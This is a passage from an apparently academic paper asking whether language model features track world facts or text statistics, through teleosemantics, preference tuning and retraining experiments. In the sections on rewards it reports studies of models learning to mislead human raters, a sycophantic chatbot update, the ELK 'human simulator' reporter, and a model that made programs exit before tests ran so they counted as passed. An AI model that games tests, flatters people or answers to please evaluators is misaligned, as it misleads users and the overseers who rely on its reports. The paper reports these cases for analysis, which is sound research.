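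### Authors between the facts and the text

Authors' beliefs and statements are therefore a third candidate, between the facts and the token statistics. A belief that a town is in Norway can lead one author to write "Norwegian", another to write "norvégienne" and a third to mention Oslo. The belief explains the variety of the texts as well as the town's location does, and it is a more direct cause of them.

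Suppose that one author writes both the context and the next token, and that each matches the author's belief about the country with probability 0.9. They agree with each other with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The accuracy of the author's belief is not part of the calculation, so the saving in loss is the same whether the author is right 95% of the time or only half the time. In the first case the feature tracks the country fairly well, and in the second it does not track the country at all. The belief has the same role here as air pressure has for the barometer. The town's location may have caused the belief, but the feature's match with the location does not separately improve prediction.

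Accuracy starts to matter when different authors write independently. Suppose a network learns from one author's documents to connect a town's name with Norway, and the next documents about the town are by someone else. If each author has a separate chance of 0.95 of being right about which of the two countries it is, their beliefs agree with probability

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

If each author were right only half the time, their beliefs would agree half the time, and what the network learned from the first author's text would not help it predict the second's. On the assumptions made here, the town's location explains why their beliefs agree, so training keeps a feature that connects the town's name with the right country because that country is the right one. The common-cause argument therefore applies to facts about the world.

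If the second author instead copies the first, they agree every time, whether or not they are right, and the common cause is the first author's statement. Most people who write about distant cities learned those cities' locations from atlases, encyclopedias and other people, so agreement among a thousand authors may come from a few sources. For facts that people mostly learn from shared sources, such as which city is a country's capital, the common-cause argument may support only those sources as the cause, not the fact itself. Williams's example of a capital that moves without the news spreading relies on this difference between the sources and the fact.

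In fiction and lies, what authors say can also differ from what they believe. Artiga and Sebastián discuss predators that avoid both bees and harmless flies that look like them. Even if the flies are more common, the predators' state plausibly represents bees, because only the danger from bees explains the avoidance. True statements have no such special role in a feature's success, because pretraining rewards a correct prediction equally in a novel and in a weather report. Where both true and fictional text support the same feature, what authors say is a better candidate for what the feature represents than what they believe.

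Some texts depend on a fact without depending on any belief about it. A gardener complains of frost in May, a diarist mentions reading outdoors at eleven at night, and a ferry company publishes a winter timetable. Each text can be evidence that a town lies far north, even if none of the writers was thinking about latitude. Their beliefs are about different things, so someone who holds that the feature tracks the writers' beliefs would have to say that it tracks a belief about frost or about daylight or about ferries. Dretske's and Schulte's arguments exclude this kind of list. Latitude is the nearest single cause that connects the cues.

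The spelling cues that Barenholtz found have a similar form, since nobody writes "learnt" because of a belief about a town's longitude. But British spelling follows the history of education and empire, which happens to be related to longitude in the places he studied. A feature built on such cues may have survived because it tracked that history rather than a town's location.

Theories of content can still disagree after all the causes are known. Neander proposed that if a nearer cause carries information about a more distant one, but not the reverse, the state represents the more distant one. Applied to text, her rule would mean that the state represents the town's location rather than writers' beliefs about it, although Schulte argues that the rule can also pick a cause that is too distant, as in the potassium case. His immediacy condition favours nearer causes, so if one shared belief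 and one fact are equally natural causes of the varied texts, it selects the belief.

The same difficulty arises when no people are involved. If software writes a weather report from a single thermometer, the reading is a common cause of every sentence about the temperature, and a feature that tracks the reading will predict the report equally well whether or not the thermometer works. If two reports are each written from a separate thermometer, the air temperature explains why the readings agree, and a network that uses one report to predict the other benefits from tracking the air temperature.

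## Which stages of training could select for tracking the world

Most facts reach the training text through authors and their sources, and pretraining rewards only a match with that text. But companies that turn a language model into a chatbot train it further, usually by giving it good answers to imitate and then rewarding the answers people prefer. If people prefer true answers, this later training might select for distal tracking even if pretraining does not. Philosophers who have applied teleosemantics to language models disagree about both stages.

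### Two descriptions of one task

When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", we can describe it as answering a question correctly or as predicting the word people usually write there. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków without the news spreading, so "Warsaw" is still the word people usually write but is no longer the correct answer. To choose between the two descriptions, he asks, as Shea does, which outcomes helped to stabilise the model's behaviour during training.

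Suppose pretraining continues after the move and nine documents in ten still have "Warsaw". A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Kraków" 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on this sentence. A model that reverses the two probabilities, and so favours the true answer, has an average loss of about 2.08. Training therefore pushes the second model towards the first. Williams concludes that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations, and favours true ones only so far as they are also probable.

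This conclusion concerns the task of the whole model. Williams allows that a model might still use the actual relations between countries and capitals as an intermediate step, and describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that shows what such a step could look like. When a model answered the question about Poland, certain layers added a vector to its activity that changed its output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing another country often moved its output towards that country's capital, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases.

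The model therefore seems to use one general relation for many countries, which takes less capacity than a separate association for each. But the vector corresponds both to the political relation between China and Beijing and to how the two names occur in text. The experiment does not show which correspondence training favoured.

### Tracking the world as a means of prediction

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a larger role for the world. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something outside language. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so. The first condition is easy to meet, because people who live in the world wrote the text. H1 and H2 differ over the second.

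Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever it achieves by predicting tokens. An ultimate function could be to describe the world accurately. They argue that pretraining can sometimes create such functions because tracking the state of affairs behind many sentences takes less storage than memorising the sentences.

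A network can save a lot of capacity by storing which country each town is in. Suppose there are 10,000 towns in 200 countries, and 1,000 sentence openings, each with a continuation that depends only on the town's country. Storing a continuation for every pairing of town and opening would take 10 million entries. Storing each town's country, and a continuation for every pairing of country and opening, would take 10,000 + 200,000 = 210,000. Limited capacity would therefore favor developing a feature for the country.

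However, the network saves just as much by storing the country in which the documents place each town. Where the documents and the map disagree, only the documents' version predicts the text. The saving explains why a network would learn a hidden variable behind the sentences, but we still need the common-cause argument to decide whether that variable is the fact or what authors say about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that probes on its activity recovered whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The network did just as well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training data, so it had not simply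 memorised games. In a later experiment, researchers altered the activity so that one player's piece appeared to belong to the other, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the features tracking the board acquired the function of carrying information about it.

Othello-GPT is good evidence that next-token prediction can favour a feature for something that no token names. But as long as the records are accurate, the moves and the rules determine the board, just as the grid walker's steps determine its position, so training could not favour tracking the board over tracking what the list of moves implies.

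Mistakes in the records would change this. Suppose someone writes down the wrong square for one move and records the rest correctly. The players choose their later moves by looking at the real board, so the later entries fit that board and not the one the record implies. A network that could recognise the mistake, perhaps because a later move would otherwise be illegal, would predict the rest of the game better by tracking the real board. Tracking the world has no such advantage in the Polish example, because people write "Warsaw" without first checking where the government sits.

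In a summary posted in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière made this part of their argument only tentatively. They think it is most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games. This makes sense because the rules of a game tie every move closely to the board, while ordinary writing is tied much more loosely to the facts.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more permissive and treat training as a form of selection, in which the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss. They think it does not matter to teleosemantics that mutations are random while training steps are not. They answer the objection that a model is trained only to predict words by saying that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict them. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook.

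Their reply shows that H1 is compatible with a loss defined only over tokens. It resembles Neander's view that there can be selection for doing one thing by doing another. But a model that predicts a textbook might be tracking physics or what physicists write about it, and we can't tell which from the fact that physics is useful for prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein present their case as a reason to reject scepticism about representation in general, and leave open what in the world a given state represents.

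Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches the opposite conclusion about pretraining. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on enough of it would predict the next token well and produce new text in the same style, so he thinks success at prediction gives a model no function that involves the world. His example resembles the author in the windowless room and has the same limitation, since ordinary text does describe the world.

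Grindrod argues that a chatbot's words get their meaning from the existing language in which the model takes part, and that theories of mental content are the wrong way to explain that meaning. On this view, the word "Warsaw" in a model's answer can refer to the city even if no feature inside the model represents it. H1 and H2 are about the features, so Grindrod could be right about the words under either hypothesis.

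### Rewarding true answers

After pretraining, developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In the next stage, preference tuning, raters compare two of the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict the raters' preferences and supplies the reward. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the comparisons themselves. If the raters prefer answer a to answer b, its loss is

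loss = −ln σ(β · [ln(p(a) / p₀(a)) − ln(p(b) / p₀(b))]),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine raters who judge answers only by factual accuracy. Training then strengthens features that help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. They conclude that these features acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. Williams agrees that feedback from people, unlike pretraining, can select against an answer because it is false.

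The Polish example shows the difference. Suppose that pretraining has left "Warsaw" at 0.9 and "Kraków" at 0.1, and that raters now compare these two answers. If a proportion q of the raters prefer "Kraków", the average loss is lowest when

new odds of "Kraków" = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β).

Let β be 0.5. If 80% of the raters know about the move and choose accordingly, the odds of "Kraków" rise from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 0.64, and feedback has corrected a mistake found in nine of ten documents. If only 20% of the raters know, the probability of "Kraków" falls below 0.01, and the model is less likely to give the right answer than it was after pretraining.

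Grindrod doubts that feedback could matter so much. He points out that models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before any fine-tuning (the general name for these later stages), and finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that he confuses how capable a system is with whether its states are about anything. Simple organisms can have such states, and a complex system can produce impressive output without them. A stage of training could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still change what counts as success for its features.

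This answers the objection as Grindrod states it. His premise is also dated, since fine-tuning has become, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe, more central to what models can do. But a narrower version of his worry remains. Most of a chatbot's features developed during pretraining, and feedback can only help explain why a feature was kept if the feature affects the answers that raters compare. Raters who ask about the distance between large cities may help preserve a general feature for location. But the weights that encode the location of one obscure village may never affect a rated answer, in which case they have still been selected only for predicting text.

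Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, because their account relies on history, two models with identical weights can differ in the functions of their features. They imagine one model that went through both stages and another that reached the same weights by coincidence in pretraining alone. Any feature that owes its function to feedback in the first model lacks that function in the second, although the two models would give the same answers to every question.

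### Raters between the facts and the reward

The calculation about Kraków includes the raters' preferences but not the location of the capital. If the government had stayed in Warsaw and the raters had falsely believed that it had moved, training would have produced the same model. This is the screening-off argument with ratings in place of text.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière that a language model's selection history is connected with the world only through human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can freely alter both the training text and the evaluations, so nothing guarantees that a model stays connected to the facts. Both objections fit the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that fine-tuning redirects features towards human beliefs.

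The last point proves less than it may seem to. Whether there was selection for a property depends on what happened, so it doesn't matter that people could have distorted the ratings if they didn't. That the connection runs through people does not settle the question either. The sailor who keeps only barometers that predict storms could stay below deck and ask a shipmate whether each storm came. As long as the shipmate went up and looked, the sailor would still keep barometers because they track air pressure.

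As with authors, it matters whether the raters check the facts independently or all rely on one source. If they share a source, training would reward its errors. Raters who care about accuracy will reject a false statement even if it is common in novels, so their feedback selects against repeating such statements. But it could still select for tracking what the raters believe rather than the facts.

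*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu from the Alignment Research Center, describes a well-known AI safety problem with the same structure. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The developers want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the first system's internal activity. They train it on cases where they are confident of the answer.

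Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

- **The direct translator** answers according to what the system's internal activity indicates about the vault.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, and gives that answer.

As long as the developers are right, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same reward. They differ if a thief takes the diamond and places a picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. Such examples would distinguish the reporters, but only if the developers knew the camera was showing a picture. If they labelled even one such case wrongly, training would favour the human simulator.

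The state of the vault corresponds to the capital of Poland, and the viewer's belief corresponds to a rater's belief. In both cases the reward depends on a person's belief, which usually matches the fact. But the two reporters are different mechanisms that would answer some questions differently, while H1 and H2 are two explanations of a single feature. Discovering which reporter a network contains would not show whether H1 or H2 is correct. Training might produce a direct translator because it was the simplest way to match people's beliefs. Training would then have selected the translator because people approved of its answers, even though it reports the facts.

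In practice, training can increase human approval without increasing correctness. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with human feedback methods on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and compared these judgements with the known solutions. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

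In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) describes a preference that could produce such a result. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people discussed personal conflicts with AI models and gave higher quality ratings to answers from models that took their side, though those answers left them less willing to repair the conflict.

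The OpenAI case and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues bear on the question less directly than the work of Wen and colleagues, because they concern agreeableness more than factual error. But they suggest that a rating can depart even from what the rater believes to be true, since people may reward an answer because it pleases them. The argument that ratings select for facts is therefore strongest where the rater can check the answer quickly and has no stake in it. A rater can look up the capital of Poland in seconds, but one with ten minutes to judge a long program has to rely much more on how convincing it looks.

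### Rewards without raters

Some training replaces the rater with an automatic check. If the model's answer is a program, a computer can run it on test inputs and reward the model if the outputs are right. Nobody's opinion of the program then affects the reward, but the reward still depends directly on passing the tests and only indirectly on the program being correct. A program that should sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three sorted lists. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned during training to make programs exit before all the tests had run, which the system counted as a pass. Training had selected for passing the tests, which led to correct programs only while writing them was the easiest way to pass.

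The gap between the two is much smaller with a proof checker. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by the rules, so unless the checker has a fault, the model cannot get the reward with an invalid proof. The remaining gap is between the formal statement and the theorem it was meant to express. But the validity of a proof is not a distal state like the location of a city, so a reward for valid proofs does not directly support H1 for the geographical feature. For geography, an automatic check would normally compare the model's answer with a stored one. If the answer key still listed "Warsaw" after the move, the check would reward "Warsaw" every time.

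Training on physical tasks can select for tracking the world more directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent models that combine images, language and robot movements, and argue that training retains some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. They do not think that having a body is enough. In an earlier robot called SayCan, a language model broke instructions down into steps the robot could carry out, but they point out that nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its features acquired no new functions. Even training on movement may not measure success at the task directly. If a robot learns by copying recorded demonstrations, the loss measures how closely its movements match the recordings. A demonstration in which a cup fell to the floor then counts as much as one in which it reached the table, unless someone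 removes the failed one from the data.

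## What a counterfactual training experiment must hold fixed

In a counterfactual training experiment, a developer trains a language model again with a single change and sees whether the geographical feature still appears. This should show what the original result depended on, but any retraining is limited in what it can show, because a city's location and the text about the city are links in one causal chain. Biologists testing which of two linked genes helps an animal don't face this limit, because they can disable either gene and leave the other working.

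### Four designs

| Design | H1 predicts | H2 predicts | What the result can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Change the world and leave the text | The same network | The same network | Nothing |
| (b) Change the text and leave the world | The feature no longer tracks location | The feature no longer tracks location | Nothing, because both original covariations break at once |
| (c) Change the wording but preserve how the text depends on the world | The feature survives | The feature survives if it relied on structural statistics and fades if it relied on shallow ones | Shallow from structural token statistics |
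| (d) Leave the data and block one route by which the gradient reaches the feature | The feature weakens if the route carries predictions that location explains | The feature weakens if the route carries predictions that it improved, whatever explains them | Can count against H1 but not against H2 |

Shallow statistics are how often particular words occur together. Structural statistics are patterns spread over so many words that they would remain if any few of those words were removed.

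To illustrate the designs, suppose a town is equally likely to be in Norway or Sweden. Each passage about the town contains one cue to its country, a surname that matches the country with probability 0.8. The next token is either a Norwegian word or a Swedish one. Half the passages are factual, and in these the next token matches the country with probability 0.9 and depends on the surname only through the country. The other half are formulaic, and in these the writer chooses a word that matches the surname 74% of the time, regardless of the country. The surname and next token also match 74% of the time in the factual passages.

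A feature could be +1 after a Norwegian surname and −1 after a Swedish one. The signal that makes its weight grow starts at 0.24, as in the weather example. Half of that signal comes from passages with Norwegian surnames and half from passages with Swedish ones.

| Case | Feature matches country | Signal from factual passages | Signal from formulaic passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
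| (a) Every town changes country | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| (b) Random surnames | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) River names replace surnames | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.043 | 0.163 |
| (d) Factual route blocked | 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (d) Formulaic route blocked | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

**Changing the world.** Nobody needs to run this experiment. The documents stay the same, so every update does too.

Replacing the surnames in the training text with random ones removes their information about the country and the next token, so the feature gains no weight, as both hypotheses predict. A more careful edit would move one town to Sweden in every document. The feature would then follow the documents rather than the town's real location. This would not by itself establish H2 for the original feature, because the edit makes the editor's decision, rather than the town's location, the common cause of the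 words about the town. Secret radio forecasts could similarly replace air pressure as the cause of a barometer's readings. The cause that sustains the feature may therefore differ before and after the edit.

Suppose we change the wording by replacing each surname with a river name that fits the country equally often but is otherwise unrelated to the surname. The factual passages would lose no signal, while the formulaic passages would lose most of theirs, keeping some only because the original surnames usually fitted the country. If the feature disappeared, that would count against H1, since the feature would seem to have depended entirely on particular words. If it survived, that would not favour H1 over a structural version of H2, because river names and next tokens would still be correlated in the text.

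Karkada and colleagues made a small change of this kind when they deleted the co-occurrences between months, 144 entries in a table with 25,000 rows and columns. Seasonal words compensated for the loss, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not. The circle therefore depends on structural statistics, at least in word vectors, where they tested it.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, changed the text much more radically. Park gave 5,075 real cities code names and generated training text from their coordinates without stating the coordinates. Each of seven tasks used a different kind of statement, such as the distance between two cities or an angle. Networks trained on different tasks arranged the cities in different shapes, but linear probes recovered the coordinates from most of the networks. Networks trained on two or three tasks had more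 similar arrangements, even when they had no task in common. So the map does not depend on one kind of statement, but it is implicit in the statements, since anyone with enough distances could work out the cities' relative positions. A structural version of H2 predicts the same result.

**Blocking a route.** Here the experimenter cancels what one kind of passage contributes to the feature's own weights and lets the rest of the network learn from everything. If the feature lost nothing when the factual passages stopped contributing, their predictions had not sustained it, which would count against H1. In the example, each kind contributes half, so both helped. The experimenter cannot learn from the numbers alone that the two kinds differ in origin, because both send the feature exactly the same signal. That requires knowing how the writers chose their words, which is information from outside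 the training run.

### Why the text cannot stay the same

A decisive experiment would have to vary the location's influence on training while keeping every statistic of the text fixed, which is impossible. If the texts are identical, the experiment is design (a) again. If the texts are different samples from the same distribution, the networks may differ by chance but not systematically. Any systematic difference between networks therefore requires a difference in some text statistic, and a defender of H2 can always attribute the result to that statistic.

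This protects H2 from refutation, but it also means that the experiments cannot support H2 in its general form, because the claim that the feature depends on some statistic or other fits every outcome. To make a testable claim, a defender of H2 has to name the statistics in advance, for example by claiming that the feature depends on surnames.

### When the alternative is harder to learn

Artiga's objection to imagining frogs with different prey also applies to retraining a network. Changing the training text changes the cause, but it may also change the outcome, which is the set of features the network develops. Whether the new network has the geographical feature may then depend on how hard that feature is to learn from the new text.

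In one of Park's tasks, for example, networks had to determine whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others. The answers depend on the coordinates, as distances do, but networks trained on this task alone failed to learn it. They succeeded when it was paired with any other task. An experimenter who replaced distances with crossings would no longer have found the map, although the text still depended on the world.

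In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed what was easy for networks to learn. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly formed. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could classify every example correctly by checking either that the numbers were equal or that the brackets nested. On the omitted strings, a network that checks nesting is nearly always right, and one that only counts is nearly always wrong. The average accuracy of 100 networks on these strings was 0.31.

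Wang and Murfet then added properly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so they are not evidence for either rule. Yet all 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and their average accuracy fell to 0.004. By Wang and Murfet's measure, the added strings made nesting a more complex solution but hardly changed the complexity of counting.

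A change of wording could make a network encode cities differently for a similarly irrelevant reason. Blocking a route has the same problem if training continues for long afterwards, because other features can come to improve the predictions that the blocked feature would have improved.

### Replaying a training run

A developer can repeat a training run and change a single update, which nobody can do with the evolution of frogs. To do so, the developer must have kept the starting weights, the order of the documents and the other random choices.

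Suppose the altered update leaves out one passage about a town. Before the update, both runs contain the same network, with the same feature and the same rivals. Right after it, their weights differ by exactly what the passage contributed. Suppose also that the update averages over 1,000 passages, the network still gives both words a probability of 0.5, and surname and next token agree. The passage then adds 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 times the step size to the feature's weight. This answers Artiga's objection for that one step, because the cause has changed and the outcome is still a weight of the original feature.

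The answer holds only briefly if the update comes early in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found an initial chaotic phase in which extremely small changes reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), an early change of size 10⁻⁷ left a substantial loss barrier between the resulting networks, meaning that the loss rises along the path between their weights. Both papers report that later changes have much less effect. An altered early update may therefore produce a network with different features, in which case Artiga's objection applies again to a comparison of the finished networks. Altering later updates is safer and can show what kept a feature, though not how it first arose.

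Replaying a run with a passage left out does not solve the problem with the text, because it removes both the passage's words and their connection with the town, as random surnames did. It only makes the change smaller and the effect easier to measure.

### Tracing features to training text

Repeating a run once for every passage would take too much computation. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a way to calculate the influence of all the passages by replaying a single run. The method calculates how fast a chosen result, such as the loss on a test, would change if each passage counted slightly more or less. This is exact for very small changes, but it may not be exact for removing a passage altogether, which is a larger change.

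*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) compared these calculations with actual retraining. The models learned multistep arithmetic from a mixture of web text and synthetic examples. The quantity that carries influence back through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over a full run of 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced usable numbers, but they predicted the effects of removing data little better than chance, with rank correlations of about 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

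The scores of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with another seed, batch size or training method, where the correlations were at most 0.09. But the same kinds of text were repeatedly among the most influential. When Lee and colleagues removed one kind, worked examples, from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. This is encouraging for tests of H1 and H2, which need to compare kinds of passage, such as factual and formulaic, rather than individual passages.

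In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced parts of a network to its training text. They mainly studied induction heads, which detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. They estimated which samples contributed most to these heads in small language models, then repeated the training with the same seeds and data order but ignored the gradients from those samples. Ignoring at most 10% of the samples delayed or suppressed the heads, while ignoring random samples had little effect.

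The heads eventually reached similar strength anyway. They even continued to develop when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples during part of training. So many samples support an induction head that removing almost any small group of them, even one that contributed, would not have stopped it from forming. If the geographical feature has equally broad support, removing a few passages will not show which passages it depended on, and the experimenter would have to remove all passages of a given kind.

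Wang and Murfet came closer to blocking a route. In a two-layer transformer, they identified the tokens whose prediction contributes most to building the induction mechanism. They gave these tokens no weight in the loss throughout training and left them in the text as context. Induction heads then hardly formed. But the whole network lost the signal from predicting those tokens, whereas design (d) removes the signal from only one feature.

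### Recognising the same feature in two networks

After a long retraining, the experimenter has to decide whether the new network contains the old feature. Individual neurons seldom match between networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five networks trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), the share rose from under 5% to nearly 6% during training.

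A feature can also be a direction that involves many neurons. Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. The autoencoder's training also depends on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed while analysing part of Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features in a collection of 131,000 recurred. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports figures below 4% for other models, counting only close, unique matches. Two lists of features can therefore differ even when they describe the same network.

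The disagreement is less serious than it appears from these figures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information relevant to prediction. The other features often lie in a low-dimensional subspace that does recur, but each autoencoder divides that subspace into different features. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found a similar contrast between whole language models, comparing ten seeds at each of five sizes. Models that differed only in seed agreed moderately on multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet probes recovered similar linguistic information from their internal activity.

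An experimenter could therefore count any group of directions from which a probe can read location as the same feature. But this rule would also count a feature the new network had built from different words for different reasons. A stricter rule could require the same cues and the same effects on predictions, and would treat the feature that responds to rivers as new. Whether the feature "survived" can depend on the rule, so the experimenter should choose the rule before seeing the results.

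Differences between seeds can also hide the effect of a change in the text. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 networks on artificial statements about cities, varying only the starting weights and the data order. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained the networks to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Accuracy on examples that mixed the two groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 networks reached 0.30. Training a poor network to reproduce a good one's internal activity improved its later accuracy, while training it to reproduce the good one's predictions did not. The networks had therefore learned representations that differed in ways that affected later accuracy, despite their similar losses.

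Suppose an experimenter takes one of those 15 networks, edits its training text and retrains with a new seed. Even if the edit has no effect, the new network will fall short of 0.30 about 95% of the time. Reusing the original starting weights may not help, because Yang and Park found that a good result depends on the combination of starting weights and data order. The usual remedy is to train many networks on each text, as Wang and Murfet did, and compare how often a feature appears. This comparison shows what training tends to produce, but it is only indirect evidence about why one network kept its feature.

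### Two descriptions of one history

Goode and Griffiths hold that explanations at different levels can both be correct, which suggests another way to read these experiments. Artiga reports that they borrowed a distinction from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A process explanation identifies the properties that caused an effect, while a programme explanation identifies a more general property that ensured that some such properties would be present. On this reading, the process explanation of each update would cite token statistics. The programme explanation would cite the town's location, which ensured that the text contained suitable statistics, whether in surnames, river names or ferry timetables.

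The complementary view accepts H2's account of how updates work, but it is strictly a form of H1, because under H2 distal tracking explains nothing. Artiga's reply to Goode and Griffiths also applies here, because location and token statistics can vary independently and so can compete as explanations. The complementary view therefore holds only for text in which the location produced the statistics, as it did in the factual passages.

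Experiments would then measure how widely each explanation applies. Someone who knew where the town was could predict the feature without knowing the words if the feature survived every change of wording that preserved the text's relation to the town, but would need to know the words if it faded after the first such change. In the example, the river names preserved 0.163 of a signal of 0.24, so about two thirds of the feature's initial growth would have happened with other words, and the remaining third depended on the surnames.

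## Experiments on training data, gradients and finished networks

Researchers have already blocked a gradient route in language models to test whether training prepares a model for words beyond the next one. They weren't comparing facts with token statistics, but their question matters for the geographical feature because a city's location seldom helps predict the token right after the city's name. In "Oslo is the largest city in Norway", the location helps predict "Norway" but hardly helps predict "is".

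### Blocking the signal from later tokens

A network's error about "Norway" also adjusts the weights that produced its earlier activity at "Oslo". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compared two explanations of why earlier activity helps with later tokens:

- **Pre-caching.** Training builds a feature at "Oslo" because it will help later, even if it does nothing for the next token.
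- **Breadcrumbs.** Training builds features that help with the next token, and these happen to help later as well.

Wu and colleagues separated selection for from selection of by using myopic training, in which later predictions can still use earlier activity, but errors in those predictions no longer adjust the earlier computation. If G(i, j) is the gradient from the loss at position j to the computation at position i, ordinary training adds up G(i, j) for every j from i onwards, while myopic training keeps only G(i, i). A feature in a myopic network may help with later tokens, but training cannot have selected it for that help, so in Sober's terms there was only selection of the later benefit.

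The first test was an artificial task that seemed to require pre-caching. A two-layer network received a series of random numbers. It usually had to repeat the latest number, but sometimes it had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. The easy way is to calculate each sine when its number arrives, before the sum is needed. Ordinary networks did this, and their error stayed below 0.1. Myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, the latter being the error of a network that always answers zero.

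Natural text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a network that could use only the current token. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit in a model of this size. The difference between the two kinds of training grew in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models had already had ordinary pretraining, so their features had formed before myopic training began.

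This experiment is the closest precedent for blocking the route by which factual passages sustain the geographical feature. It shows that experimenters can remove one source of a feature's training signal without changing the text, then measure what is lost. But Wu and colleagues divided the signal by the position of the predicted token, and both parts come from errors in predicting text. Testing H1 would require dividing the signal by how the passages came to be written.

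### Which signal built a feature

Blocking a route changes the network, and other features may then develop differently. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a method that leaves the training run as it was. They train a network and fit a probe for some feature. Then they repeat the run with the same seed and data order, and at every step they divide the update into three parts:

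- The **direct** part comes from predicting the next token with the activity at the point where they measure the feature.
- The **pre-cached** part comes from predicting later tokens with that activity.
- The **shared** part comes from predictions that do not use that activity at all. It still affects the feature, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

For each part they calculate how quickly it reduces the mismatch

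½ (feature now − feature in the finished network)²,

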